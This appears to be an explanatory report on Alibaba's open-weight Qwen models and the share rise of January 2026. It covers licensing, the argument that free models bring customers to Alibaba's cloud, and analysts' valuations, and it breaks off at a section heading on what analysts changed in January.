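# Alibaba's open-source AI strategy and the investor reaction of January 2026

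## What Alibaba said in January 2026, and the background to it

Alibaba Group is a Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company based in Hangzhou. It also develops the Qwen family of AI models, and since 2023 it has made many of them free for anyone to download. On 12 January 2026 its New York shares rose by more than 10% amid reports that Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads. The next day the company called its "commitment to openness" a defining feature of its AI work in 2025. By then Alibaba had also promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure, which raises the question of how it will earn that money back while giving models away.

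The January statement comes from a review of 2025 by the staff of Alizila, Alibaba's own news outlet. Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing, storage and access to models, later republished it. Alizila's staff argued that Alibaba had leaned into open-source software instead of "gatekeeping capabilities", and that this had "helped developers and companies build faster and at lower cost". As evidence of adoption, they cited more than 700 million downloads and more than 180,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models. Derivative models are those that other people have made by further training or converting a released model. Another figure often quoted with these, nearly 400 released models, is not in the review. The Qwen team gave it to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, whose report ran as China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source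 AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the number of released models had passed 460 by August.

Neither count measures speed or cost, and the review offers only examples of those. A Nigerian startup, Cereloop, uses a Qwen model to deliver science and mathematics lessons where internet access is poor. Developers adapted another to handle Vietnamese better. The chip maker Nvidia built Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model for reasoning about the physical world, on a third. Researchers at Berkeley used the same Qwen model as the Vietnamese project to cheaply reproduce a well-known result about how models learn to reason. Free weights probably saved all these people money, but Alizila's staff did not say how much.

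All four examples are based on small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The review describes Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's 2025 flagship, as a model for complex coding, not as an example of openness. Alizila's staff also wrote that Alibaba had "accelerated the development of proprietary models" during the year. So even on the day of the statement, openness was only part of what the company was doing.

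### What "open" covers

A language model is a neural network, a fixed pattern of arithmetic that uses a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the network, which means running it over a large amount of text and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. Training is the expensive part, and its result is a file of weights. The maker of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers and sells access through an app or a paid interface. The maker of an open-weight model posts the file publicly, so anyone can download it and run the model on their own machines, with no connection to the maker, or train it further on their own data.

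Alibaba calls this "open source", and so does most of the press. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that approves open-source software licences, uses the term more strictly. It regards open weights as a milestone that still leaves out the training code and dataset. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists four things that the makers of an AI system must release for it to count as open source: the software that prepared the training data, the software that trained the system, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that they can legally share. They must describe in detail any data they cannot share. Volunteers who tried the definition out on existing models passed OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI. They failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, which are commonly called open, and neither list includes Qwen.

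The difference matters for one of Alibaba's own arguments for openness. In Alizila's *Alibaba’s Open-Source AI Journey*, a page from early 2025, the company said open source brings transparency because researchers can "inspect code and training data". The same page says Alibaba released code, weights and documentation with its first open model, but does not list training data. A researcher with the weights can test how a Qwen model behaves and study its inner workings, but cannot look up what Alibaba trained it on. The weights are enough for the page's other arguments, that small companies get technology they could not afford to build and that outsiders can improve on it.

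The file's licence determines what people may do with it, and licences differ from model to model. Apache 2.0 is a common permissive licence, first written for software. Under *The Apache License, Version 2.0*, from the Apache Software Foundation, the copyright holder grants every user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy the work, change it, and pass on the original or the changed version. Distributors must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they have changed, and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They need not pay the author or publish their own improvements.

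For a company in Alibaba's position two consequences follow. A rival cloud provider may take a model under this licence, host it, and charge customers for using it, without sharing the proceeds. And because the grant is irrevocable, Alibaba can decline to release its next model but cannot call back the last one. (There is some legal doubt underneath all this. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright applies to model parameters at all, and if it does not, a copyright licence adds little to the act of publishing the file.)

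### From the first release to the statement

Alibaba published its first open models, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-7B and a version for conversation, in August 2023. Xinhua describes Alibaba as the first major Chinese technology company to release a home-grown language model to the public. Meta had released the weights of its first Llama model that February, according to a PBS explainer. Alibaba released larger and smaller versions of Qwen in December, and in September 2024 it released about 100 Qwen2.5 models, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. This range probably explains much of Qwen's popularity, because users can find a model that fits their hardware, whether that is a laptop or a rack of servers. By February 2025 Alizila counted over 90,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than Llama had, and the January 2026 figure is twice that.

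On 24 February 2025, Alibaba Group's *Alibaba to Invest RMB380 billion in AI and Cloud Infrastructure* (2025) announced that the company would invest 380 billion yuan over three years, more than its total spending on AI and cloud in the previous decade. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called cloud computing Alibaba's clearest source of revenue from AI. Neither the announcement nor the shorter version that Alibaba Group filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange the same day mentions open models. Alibaba's executives have elsewhere linked the company's free release of models to this spending.

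Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025, again with open weights. *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025) presents the release as part of the rush of Chinese models that followed the success of DeepSeek, a rival Chinese lab that also publishes its weights. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3-Max at its annual Apsara conference in September, where Wu said the company would go beyond its February commitment. The shares reached a four-year high.

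The Qwen app, a consumer chatbot, followed on 17 November. China Daily's *China's open-source AI model launches consumer chatbot to claim mass market* (2025) reports that Alibaba presented it as a personal assistant built on its open models. Alibaba says the app had 30 million monthly users within 23 days. The app lets Alibaba reach ordinary users without going through developers, and steer them to its shopping, travel and map services.

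On Friday, January 9, a consultancy called AIBase published research based on Hugging Face data that put Qwen's downloads above 700 million. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported it on Monday, January 12. Alibaba's US-listed shares, each of which represents eight ordinary shares, closed up more than 10% in New York that day. The rise followed what Tenebruso (2026), in *Why Alibaba Stock Soared Today*, called "several positive developments", including the downloads. Alibaba's statement about openness came on Tuesday, too late to have caused Monday's rise.

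### Who reported it

Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post. The newspaper disclosed this in its story about the statement, *Alibaba reaffirms open-source AI commitment as tech giant hails Qwen achievements*, and Tenebruso mentioned it too. But Lahiri (2026), writing for the financial news service Benzinga, did not mention it in *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm*, which relayed the newspaper's Monday report, or two days later when relaying its report on the statement.

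A Hong Kong daily, a state news agency, an American news service and a stock-market columnist all covered the story, but their claims come from far fewer sources. The account of Alibaba's strategy comes from Alibaba. The download total comes from Hugging Face's data, by way of AIBase in one version and the Qwen team in another. Both versions include the claim that Qwen's downloads in December 2025 exceeded those of the next eight model families combined. The numbers could still be right. Hugging Face is an American company with no obvious stake in flattering Alibaba, and it shows download counts publicly, though what it counts as a download is a separate question. But an investor who saw the figure in four places had not seen it independently confirmed.

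*Why Alibaba's Open-Source AI Strategy Is Winning Big* (Lahiri, 2026), also published by Benzinga, reported that Qwen's adoption was surging while "analysts re-rate the stock", a phrase that later accounts have relied on. A re-rating is a change in how much investors will pay for each unit of a company's earnings. If a company earns $8 a share and its price goes from $120 to $160 while earnings stay the same, investors have re-rated it from 15 times earnings to 20.

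Lahiri's article contains little evidence that analysts were re-rating Alibaba. The only analyst it names, Charlene Liu of the bank HSBC, had written on the Friday that Alibaba's cloud business could sustain its revenue growth as long as demand for AI stayed strong. Unnamed analysts also thought that higher spending on the cloud might support profits beyond current forecasts. Neither view is a re-rating, because one concerns revenue and the other earnings. No one in the article raises a price target or argues that Alibaba deserves a higher multiple. Some analysts did make such arguments, before and after January, but the phrase is a journalist's summary and should not count as evidence of those arguments.

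### Three views of the strategy

Alibaba thinks the models need not earn money directly. "We run a cloud computing business," its chairman, Joe Tsai, told an audience in Hong Kong in November 2025. He said that people who run AI need computing, and that some of them will rent it from Alibaba, along with storage, security and other services. According to Fortune's company profile, *Alibaba Group Holding*, the company hopes that developers who learned on Qwen will be likely to join its cloud later out of habit.

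Analysts who favour Alibaba start from the same picture when they judge what the company is worth. Gary Yu and colleagues at Morgan Stanley wrote in a research note quoted by Fortune (2025) that Alibaba had "China's best AI enabler thesis", meaning roughly that it stood to gain by supplying what other companies need to use AI. An investor can agree without caring much about openness, because on this view the free models are useful publicity for a business whose value lies in data centres and customers.

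Sceptics doubt that the downloads will bring Alibaba paying customers. Somebody who runs Qwen on their own hardware, or on a rival's cloud, adds to the download count but pays Alibaba nothing. Some also expect governments to hinder the use of Chinese models abroad. In July, Karl Bode (2026) of the technology blog Techdirt, who thinks such measures foolish, warned that the Trump administration was preparing to act against Chinese models.

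People who accept the 700 million figure can still disagree about how many users become paying customers of Alibaba Cloud after the download, and how many of those customers would have come anyway. A fast-growing cloud business fits Tsai's account, but it would also fit a general shortage of computing that raises every provider's sales. People can also disagree about what shareholders thought they were buying on 12 January, whether shareholders still think so, and whether the growth justifies the cost. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alibaba Q2 2027* (2026) reports that in the quarter to September 2026, Alibaba's AI cloud revenue grew 53% on the year before, while its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was negative by 34.47 billion yuan.

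It is unclear how long Alibaba's openness will last. The company has a reason to keep releasing its best models if free ones bring in enough cloud business, but it has a reason to stop if the best ones sell well by themselves. In November 2026 it launched its new flagship as a closed model, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that less than three weeks later the company published the weights of a much smaller model from the same generation.

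## Alibaba's case: free models bring customers to its cloud

At the University of Hong Kong in November 2025, an associate dean of the business school asked Joe Tsai how Alibaba made money by being so generous with its models. Tsai replied that the company didn't make money from AI and, as Lahiri reported, pointed instead to its cloud business.

Tsai also said that the true measure of AI's success was adoption and not the sophistication of the models, according to HKU Business School's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China’s Economic Growth* (2025). This would be a strange standard for a company that lived by selling models, since a popular free model brings in nothing by itself. It suits a company that sells something else the model's users need. Tsai drew this distinction in Dubai in February 2026, at the World Governments Summit, an annual meeting of politicians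 and executives. As Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) recounts, he contrasted companies that only develop models, which find it hard to earn money from open ones, with "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google, which also own data centres and applications. Alibaba earns money, he said, because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure". (Inference is the industry's word for running a trained model.)

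Eddie Wu, the chief executive, predicted in a September 2025 keynote speech that large models would become the next operating system and that an "AI cloud" would be the computer they run on. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives the speech in English. Wu wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of the AI era. Google lets phone makers use its Android operating system for free and earns money from searches and app purchases on those phones. Wu thought that perhaps five or six cloud platforms worldwide would be big enough to meet future demand, and he intends Alibaba's to be one of them.

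Unlike Android, which leads people back to Google, an open Qwen model contains nothing that leads them back to Alibaba. In most markets, a phone maker that wants Google's app store has had to install Google's search as well. Tsai admitted Qwen's limitation in Paris in June 2026. According to *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026), a machine-made transcript, he said that a downloaded Qwen model "will have nothing to do with Alibaba" and that the company cannot charge for it. He added that the people who use it "could also buy compute from us". Alibaba's case therefore depends on how many of them buy compute from it.

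On a results call in February 2025, Wu predicted that 90% of tokens, the fragments of words that models produce, would come from cloud computing networks, because very large models run most efficiently there. MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025) has the transcript. If he is right, most people who adopt a large model will rent computing power, and Alibaba will have to compete for their business.

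In a conversation published by Stanford GSB (2026), Tsai told students that Alibaba had no "well-designed grand plan" for its AI businesses, and that each got attention because it had some success of its own. In Paris he credited his colleagues for the open releases. The business argument may therefore be partly a later justification for what Alibaba's engineers were already doing, though it could still be a good argument.

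### From a download to a cloud bill

A retailer might want software to sort customer complaints. One of its engineers can download a free Qwen model from Hugging Face or from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for sharing models. ModelScope had more than 18 million users in September 2025, according to Alibaba Cloud. The engineer needs no contract or budget, so she can try the model the same afternoon, and Alibaba earns nothing at this stage.

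If the results look promising, she trains the model further on a few thousand old complaints that staff have already sorted. This is where the retailer may first need to rent something. In the usual format each parameter takes up two bytes of memory, so a model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Training the whole model in the standard way takes around 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must also store the latest correction to each weight and a running record of earlier ones. That comes to 112 gigabytes, which is more than any gaming card holds. (Cheaper methods exist that train only a small set of added weights, and many people use them.)

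Training ends after some hours or days, but once the retailer starts using the model, it needs a computer for as long as complaints keep arriving. It also needs a database, backup storage, networking and security. It could buy its own servers or go to another cloud provider. If it goes to Alibaba, much of the bill will be for services other than AI. On the August 2025 results call, transcribed in AllMind's *Q1 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*, Alibaba's managers said that AI applications were also driving growth in ordinary computing and storage. A year later, on the call transcribed in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, Wu made the same point about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

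In Hong Kong, Tsai compared the arrangement to a hotel. Travellers could build their own accommodation, but they rent a room and also pay for room service.

Later the retailer may want a stronger model than it wants to run itself. Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio platform sells access to Qwen models, including closed flagships, and usually charges by the token. The engineer already knows how Qwen responds to instructions, so this is an easy next purchase. Wu said in February 2025 that more than 290,000 companies and developers had used Qwen through the platform, and by September Alibaba Cloud put the figure at over a million corporate and individual users. Neither figure shows how many of them began with a free download. By August 2026 Alibaba's model and application services had annualized revenue of over 16 billion yuan, according to Statementdog, so Tsai's remark that Alibaba doesn't make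 money from AI was out of date within nine months.

### Why making one good free can pay

Economists call two goods complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Models and computing are complements because AI requires both. Suppose a translation job is worth 10 yuan to a shop, the computing for it costs 6 yuan, and the model's maker charges a fee of 5. The shop will buy neither. If the maker waives the fee, the shop will buy 6 yuan of computing. In 2002 the software engineer Joel Spolsky described this as a general strategy in his industry, where companies try to make the products used alongside their own as cheap as possible.

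It does not follow that giving the model away is profitable. Call the profit that Alibaba could have made by charging for the model F. Call the extra computing that people buy because the model is free D, Alibaba's share of that extra computing s, and its profit on each unit m. Then free release pays if

s × m × D > F.

The strongest part of the case is that Alibaba gives up little revenue by making its models free, because it could charge very little for them in China. Tsai said in Dubai that paying for a model through an online interface had "never been a primary business model" in China, where subscription software never fully caught on (Business Today, 2026). *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* reports that Chinese companies spend about $50 billion on software, less than a tenth of what American companies spend, and that more than 500 Chinese AI models were competing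 for customers in September 2025. Alibaba also needs the models for its own shopping, travel and map services, so it would have paid to train many of them anyway. But the revenue it gives up grows as the models improve and customers become willing to pay for them, which is a reason to expect Alibaba to stop giving away its best models first.

The share s is more awkward, because a free model raises demand for every provider's computing. A cloud provider with 2% of the market would mainly be helping its rivals. Alibaba is in a better position in China, where it had 35.8% of the AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, more than the next three companies combined, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia cited by KrASIA, a technology news site. If Chinese firms that adopt Qwen choose a cloud provider as other firms do, more than a third of what they spend will go to Alibaba. It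 has no such lead in Europe or America.

Tsai thinks Alibaba can win a larger share of Qwen's users than it has of the cloud market overall. In Paris he said that its engineers develop the infrastructure "hand-in-glove with the model", which makes it one of the most efficient places for others to train their models. Wu told investors in August 2026 that Alibaba's own chips and models were working better together. This is plausible, since engineers who design both can tune each to the other. But neither compared the price of using Qwen on Alibaba's cloud with the price on a rival's, and rivals can download the same weights and tune their own machines to run them.

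Alibaba also rents computing to people who use other companies' models. Wu said that Kimi K3, from the rival lab Moonshot, was already running on Alibaba's newest chips for outside customers. According to Statementdog's summary of the Q&A, Alibaba's managers said that income from other developers' models was not small and that the profit margin was about the same as on Qwen. This supports the complements argument, because any good free model can bring Alibaba business. But it also raises the question of why Alibaba should pay to train its own model when DeepSeek and Moonshot release theirs for free.

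### Why hundreds of models

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Alibaba kept extending Qwen to new sizes and tasks, and that developers came to reuse its models as components in many different products. In China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, described the result as "full-scale and full-modality" openness, meaning models of every size and for every kind of material, such as text, images and sound. One excellent model would have been enough to show off Alibaba's abilities, so this range suggests that it had a further aim.

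The sizes matter because of memory and running costs. At two bytes per parameter, a model with half a billion parameters takes up about one gigabyte and can run on a phone. A 72-billion model takes up 144 gigabytes and needs two or more data-centre chips, unless someone compresses it. An ordinary model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce each token, so the 72-billion model does 48 times as much work as one with 1.5 billion. A firm with millions of simple requests will want the smallest model that is good enough, while a firm with a few hard ones will want the largest it can afford. Alibaba would lose one of these firms to another developer if it released only one size.

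Alibaba divides the family by task as well. Qwen3-Coder writes software, Qwen3-VL interprets images, and Qwen-Audio, from 2023, processes speech and other sound. A smaller specialised model can often do one of these jobs more cheaply than a very large general one. According to Alizila's *Joe Tsai on Alibaba’s AI Leadership*, Tsai argued in February 2025 that the contest for the best general AI was giving way to models designed for practical uses.

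Alibaba's models have been covering more languages as its cloud business expands into more countries. The Qwen2.5 models of September 2024 covered more than 29 languages, and a year later Alibaba Cloud gave the number as 119 languages and dialects. In September 2025 Alibaba Cloud had data centres in 29 regions, and it announced its first in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, along with more capacity in countries such as Malaysia and South Korea. A model that handles Portuguese well is worth more to Alibaba if the company can also rent out computers in Brazil.

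The total, which had passed 460 models by August 2026, probably exaggerates the variety, because developers usually publish a model of a given size in several forms, such as a raw version for further training, a version that follows instructions, and compressed copies of each. The small models spread easily because they run on cheap hardware, but for the same reason their users have little need for a cloud. Cereloop's pupils in Nigeria, for example, have little internet access, so a distant data centre is of limited use to them. Alibaba has to hope that some of these users will come to need larger models and stay with Qwen when they do.

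### What outsiders built

The derivative models Alibaba likes to mention show how much others can do with a free model. The cheapest is TinyZero, from researchers at Berkeley. In January 2025 DeepSeek had reported that a model could learn to reason by trial and error. Its researchers gave a huge model problems, scored the answers automatically, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Eventually the model began to stop partway through a problem and reconsider its approach, which the researchers called an "aha moment". The Berkeley team tried the method on simple number puzzles with Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters, and saw the model learn to check its own attempts. This cost them under $30. Without free weights, they would have had to train a base model first, which would have cost far more. But Alibaba Cloud would have earned less than $30 from the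 project even if the team had spent all the money there.

NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-7B is a more commercial product. The chip maker started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles images, video and text, and trained it further to judge, for instance, what a robot should do next. Arcee-VyLinh is the Vietnamese model built on Qwen2.5-3B. Alibaba Cloud rightly presents all three as signs of Qwen's influence. NVIDIA in particular could have started from almost any open model. However, Alibaba does not say that anyone involved rented its computers, and NVIDIA is especially unlikely to need them.

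Sea-Lion, a set of models for Southeast Asian languages from Singapore's national AI programme, fits the argument much better. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* reports that in November 2025 the programme switched from Meta's Llama to Qwen, running on Alibaba's cloud. An outside developer chose the free model and the paid computing together, as Tsai would have hoped. It is less clear whether Univa, a Korean startup with 15 people, supports the argument. Its chief executive told Alizila that it could not have competed with larger companies without Qwen, and it reportedly cut its costs by 30%, but Alizila did not mention whose computers it uses.

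### Other reasons to give models away

Alibaba offers reasons for openness that have little to do with selling computing. One on Alizila's list is that outsiders improve the models. The Berkeley researchers published their method, so Alibaba's engineers could learn from it for free. But a permissive licence doesn't require anyone to publish improvements, and a company that makes Qwen much better for its own purposes has every reason to keep its work private. Academics and hobbyists may share a lot, but Alibaba can't rely on that.

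People in the industry often give recruitment as a reason for publishing models, though it is not on Alizila's list. Researchers tend to like working where others can read and use their work. The Qwen team won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and such publicity presumably helps with hiring. Openness has also improved Alibaba's general reputation. Fortune put the company on its 2025 list of companies that "change the world" because of the Qwen releases.

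Alibaba would gain more if Qwen became a standard. When many developers use a model, others publish tools for it and versions of it, which attract more developers. Rai describes this cycle and adds that Alibaba strengthens it by offering Qwen through its cloud to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa. She quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face's staff wrote that Qwen had become "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to train further or put to use. Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives by then. But Alibaba might not profit from Qwen becoming a standard, because rival clouds can offer it too and have more reason to do so as it becomes more standard.

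Tsai also presents openness as an answer to governments' fears. In Dubai he said that a government that runs an open model on its own machines can "claim sovereignty and claim ownership of the model". In Paris he told a mostly European audience that open models would protect them from a foreign "kill switch" and let them keep their data private. When his interviewer asked how Europe could trust China, he said, "you can't", and recommended not relying on a single supplier. This is a good argument for using Qwen but an odd one for a cloud company to make, because the governments most persuaded by it will run Qwen in their own data centres.

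Conditions in China also favour open release. Fortune (2026) argues that Chinese AI companies lean towards it because they have less capital than American ones, less access to advanced chips, and a smaller pool of profits at home. Government policy probably encourages it too. Hugging Face describes China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 as a shift towards large-scale deployment of AI across the economy, which free models make cheaper. ABI Research's *Chinese Hyperscalers and Model Developers Expand Open-Source AI Contributions* traces decades of state funding for open software in China back to a Chinese version of the Linux operating system in 1999. These conditions did not oblige Alibaba to publish Qwen, but they suggest that it might have released some models even if it expected few cloud customers from them.

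### What 1,000 adopters might bring in

The cloud argument depends on how many adopters of Alibaba's free models rent its cloud and how much they spend there. Suppose 1,000 firms adopt a free Qwen model. Alibaba's yearly revenue from the group is 1,000 times the share that runs the model on Alibaba Cloud, times the average amount each of those firms spends there in a year. The highest share in the table, 36%, is roughly Alibaba's share of the Chinese AI cloud market. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

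| Share that runs Qwen on Alibaba Cloud | 5,000 yuan a year each | 50,000 yuan a year each | 500,000 yuan a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (20 firms) | 100,000 yuan | 1 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| 10% (100 firms) | 500,000 yuan | 5 million yuan | 50 million yuan |
| 36% (360 firms) | 1.8 million yuan | 18 million yuan | 180 million yuan |

Doubling either number doubles the revenue, but spending can vary far more than the share. A share of 10% can rise tenfold at most, whereas a car maker that trains driving software may spend a thousand times as much as a startup trying out a chatbot. An average can also hide that a few customers account for most of the revenue. If 99 firms spend 5,000 yuan each and one spends 5 million, that one firm accounts for 91% of the revenue. At those spending levels, one more large manufacturer would bring Alibaba more revenue than 900 more startups.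 Tsai seems to see it this way too, since the customers he named in Paris were BMW, Siemens and Bosch. He said BMW and Siemens use Alibaba Cloud for their operations in China, but he did not say that Qwen had brought them there.

The table also overstates the free model's effect by attributing to it every firm that rents from Alibaba. In the middle of the bottom row, 360 firms spend 18 million yuan. If all of them would have adopted another free model without Qwen, and 330 would have run it on Alibaba Cloud anyway because it is the largest provider in China, then Qwen brought in only 30 firms and 1.5 million yuan, a twelfth of the table's figure. If many of the 360 would otherwise have used no AI at all, the true figure is much closer to 18 million. The case for free models depends above all on how much more Alibaba sells with them than it would have sold without them.

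Alibaba could narrow the range by publishing how many of its new cloud customers had first used an open Qwen model, and how much they then spent. In his prepared remarks to investors in August 2026, Wu said that a thriving open-source ecosystem drives demand for Alibaba's cloud and creates a "virtuous cycle". He gave download numbers and cloud revenue growth, but no figure connecting the two.

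## The analysts' case: valuing Alibaba as an AI and cloud company

Analysts who recommend Alibaba's shares can value its cloud business without knowing how many Qwen users become cloud customers. They can take the cloud's revenue from the company's accounts, forecast its growth, and estimate what a business growing that fast is worth, and most view the result favorably. But the claim that they re-rated the stock in January 2026 is largely wrong.

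### Earnings and the multiple

A share price equals earnings per share times a multiple. The company in the earlier example earns $8 a share and trades at 15 times earnings, or $120. If investors come to expect earnings of $10 and still pay 15 times, the price rises to $150 without a re-rating. A re-rating is a change in the multiple, which can move in the opposite direction to earnings. If earnings fell to $7 and the multiple rose to 20, the price would rise by a sixth to $140, even though profit had fallen by an eighth.

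Investors pay a higher multiple of earnings mainly when they expect profit to grow faster or for longer, which is why cloud companies tend to have higher multiples than retailers. *China Internet*, a report from the brokerage Bernstein (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026), listed Alibaba's shopping rivals PDD and JD at about 9 and 11 times expected 2026 earnings, and Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet at about 25 and 28. At about 20 times, Alibaba looks expensive if it is valued as a retailer but cheap if it is valued as a Chinese Amazon.

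Some of that multiple of 20 has nothing to do with AI, though. Alibaba was losing a lot of money on quick commerce, the fast delivery of meals and groceries. Zhu and colleagues expected its adjusted earnings to fall from 141 billion yuan to 85 billion in one year, then recover to 132 billion the next. At an unchanged share price, the multiple would rise from 18 to 27, then fall to 20. An investor who pays 27 times a bad year's earnings may simply expect the delivery losses to shrink.

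### Adding up the parts

Alibaba's businesses are too different to value well with a single multiple. S&P Global's *Alibaba outlook by new divisions* (2025) forecast that the Chinese shopping division would bring in about 565 billion yuan in 2026, more than half of group revenue, with the cloud growing fastest. In a sum-of-the-parts valuation, an analyst values each business separately, usually by comparing it with similar companies, and adds up the results.

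In November 2025, the Chinese brokerage CITIC Securities valued Alibaba's businesses separately and reached a total of $206 per US-listed share. According to Stock News' *CITIC Securities Maintains "Buy" Rating on Alibaba-W (09988)* (2025), it valued the Chinese shopping business at 10 times operating profit, the cloud business at 5 times sales, international shopping at 1 times sales, and quick commerce at zero. Stock News' *SWS Research Maintains "Buy" Rating on Alibaba-W (09988)* (2025) reports that another broker, SWS Research, reached $203 a month later by the same general method.

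This example applies CITIC's multiples for shopping and the cloud to an invented company, with figures in billions of yuan. In the second year, the company's shopping profit falls by 10% and its cloud sales grow by 40%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping: profit × 10 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 90 × 10 = 900 |
| Cloud: sales × 5 | 150 × 5 = 750 | 210 × 5 = 1,050 |
| Value of the company | 1,750 | 1,950 |
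| Total profit, if the cloud keeps a tenth of its sales | 115 | 111 |
| Value divided by profit | 15.2 | 17.6 |

Profit falls slightly, but the value rises by 11%. The analyst has not raised the multiple for either business. The company's overall multiple rises because the cloud is now a larger part of the company.

The result depends heavily on the cloud's multiple, and analysts disagree about that. Morgan Stanley's *3QF26 Preview* (Yu, Lau and Wang, 8 January) valued Alibaba's parts at $240 a share, including $84 for the cloud. That $84 a share comes to about $200 billion in total, roughly 8 times the cloud's yearly sales and 90 times its yearly operating profit at the pace the bank expected for the December quarter. Goldman Sachs had valued the same business at $43 a share in September, up from $36, according to Stock News (2025). The cloud's annual growth had risen from 26% to 34% in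 the meantime, but that hardly explains a value nearly twice as high.

The method can also overvalue a company by leaving out costs. Yu and colleagues expected quick commerce to lose 23 billion yuan in the December quarter, so valuing it at zero, as CITIC did, assumes that the losses will end before they do much damage. They also expected the "All Others" segment to lose 7 billion yuan, about double the previous quarter's loss, and blamed the Qwen app and the cost of training models. The cloud segment was expected to earn 3.9 billion yuan. "All Others" includes many unrelated businesses, so AI does not account for the whole loss. But an analyst who values the cloud segment on its sales includes Qwen's contribution while leaving out much of the cost of training it.

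Morgan Stanley based its price target (an estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year's time) on Alibaba's future cash rather than on the sum of the parts. It forecast the cash Alibaba would generate each year and reduced each amount by roughly 10% for every year of waiting, because money later is worth less than money now. This gave $180, a quarter less than the sum of the parts. Yu and colleagues expected free cash flow to be negative until March 2027. By their figures, about three-fifths of the value of Alibaba's operations comes from cash it will generate after March 2036. Nobody can forecast that cash well, and a small change in the assumed growth rate would change the target substantially.

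### The favourable case

In "China's Best AI Enabler", Yu and colleagues argued that Alibaba had the largest cloud infrastructure in China and would win market share as Chinese companies took up AI. They expected cloud revenue to have grown by 35% in the December quarter and to grow by 40% in the year to March 2027, with a steady profit margin of 9%. They thought Alibaba would probably spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had promised.

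Morgan Stanley had used the same phrase four months earlier. Hsu and Ding (2025) quoted it in *Alibaba gains $50 billion value after AI progress fuels rally* on 1 September, when the shares rose more than 19% in Hong Kong after Alibaba reported better cloud sales than investors had expected. Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo Markets, told them that Alibaba was preparing for a lasting role in technology and "not just retail dominance". The case for valuing Alibaba as an AI company was already well known by January.

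Several analysts stressed that Alibaba is a full-stack company, with its own chips, data centres, models and apps. Jiong Shao of Barclays called it the only full-stack AI leader among Chinese cloud companies and expected a ninth straight quarter of faster cloud growth, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Q4 Earnings Preview* (2026). Alibaba itself publicised a mid-January report in which Goldman Sachs cited this range in calling it one of the best-placed very large Chinese stocks for the long term. Full-stack ownership is financially attractive because it makes Alibaba less dependent on other companies' chips and guarantees its cloud business customers in the form of its own apps. However, GMT8 Press' *Goldman Sachs* (2026), a summary of what is probably the same report, names Pinduoduo, PDD's discount shopping business, as the bank's recommended focus. The two views are compatible, since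 Goldman may have preferred Pinduoduo only for the time being.

Jefferies called Alibaba its "top pick in 2026". Ali Ahmed (2026) reports in *Morgan Stanley and Jefferies Cut Price Targets on Alibaba (BABA)* that the firm chose it for its opportunities in AI and cloud and its attempt to bring all kinds of consumer spending onto one platform. Jefferies also liked Alibaba's progress in quick commerce, so its recommendation rested on retail as well as cloud.

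HSBC's favourable view had also depended on both cloud and shopping. Charlene Liu's comment in January was about cloud growth. But in September, HSBC had cut its forecast of Alibaba's earnings per share by 14%, kept its Buy rating, and said it expected faster growth in shopping to benefit the shares too, according to iTiger's *Alibaba Approaches Historical Turning Point with Cloud Computing, AI, and Instant Retail*. By January, faster growth in shopping looked doubtful. Yu and colleagues expected growth in the fees that merchants pay Alibaba to slow from 10% to 3%.

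A favourable rating from a bank is weak evidence on its own. Morgan Stanley discloses that it had helped Alibaba sell securities in the past year, had received investment-banking fees from the company, and hoped to earn more. It also states that it does not tie analysts' pay to particular deals. Its note shows that 86% of the analysts covering Alibaba rated the shares the equivalent of Buy, while Morgan Stanley gives that rating to 41% of all the shares it covers. Because most analysts already rate Alibaba a Buy, changes in their price targets are more informative than the ratings.

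### What analysts changed in January

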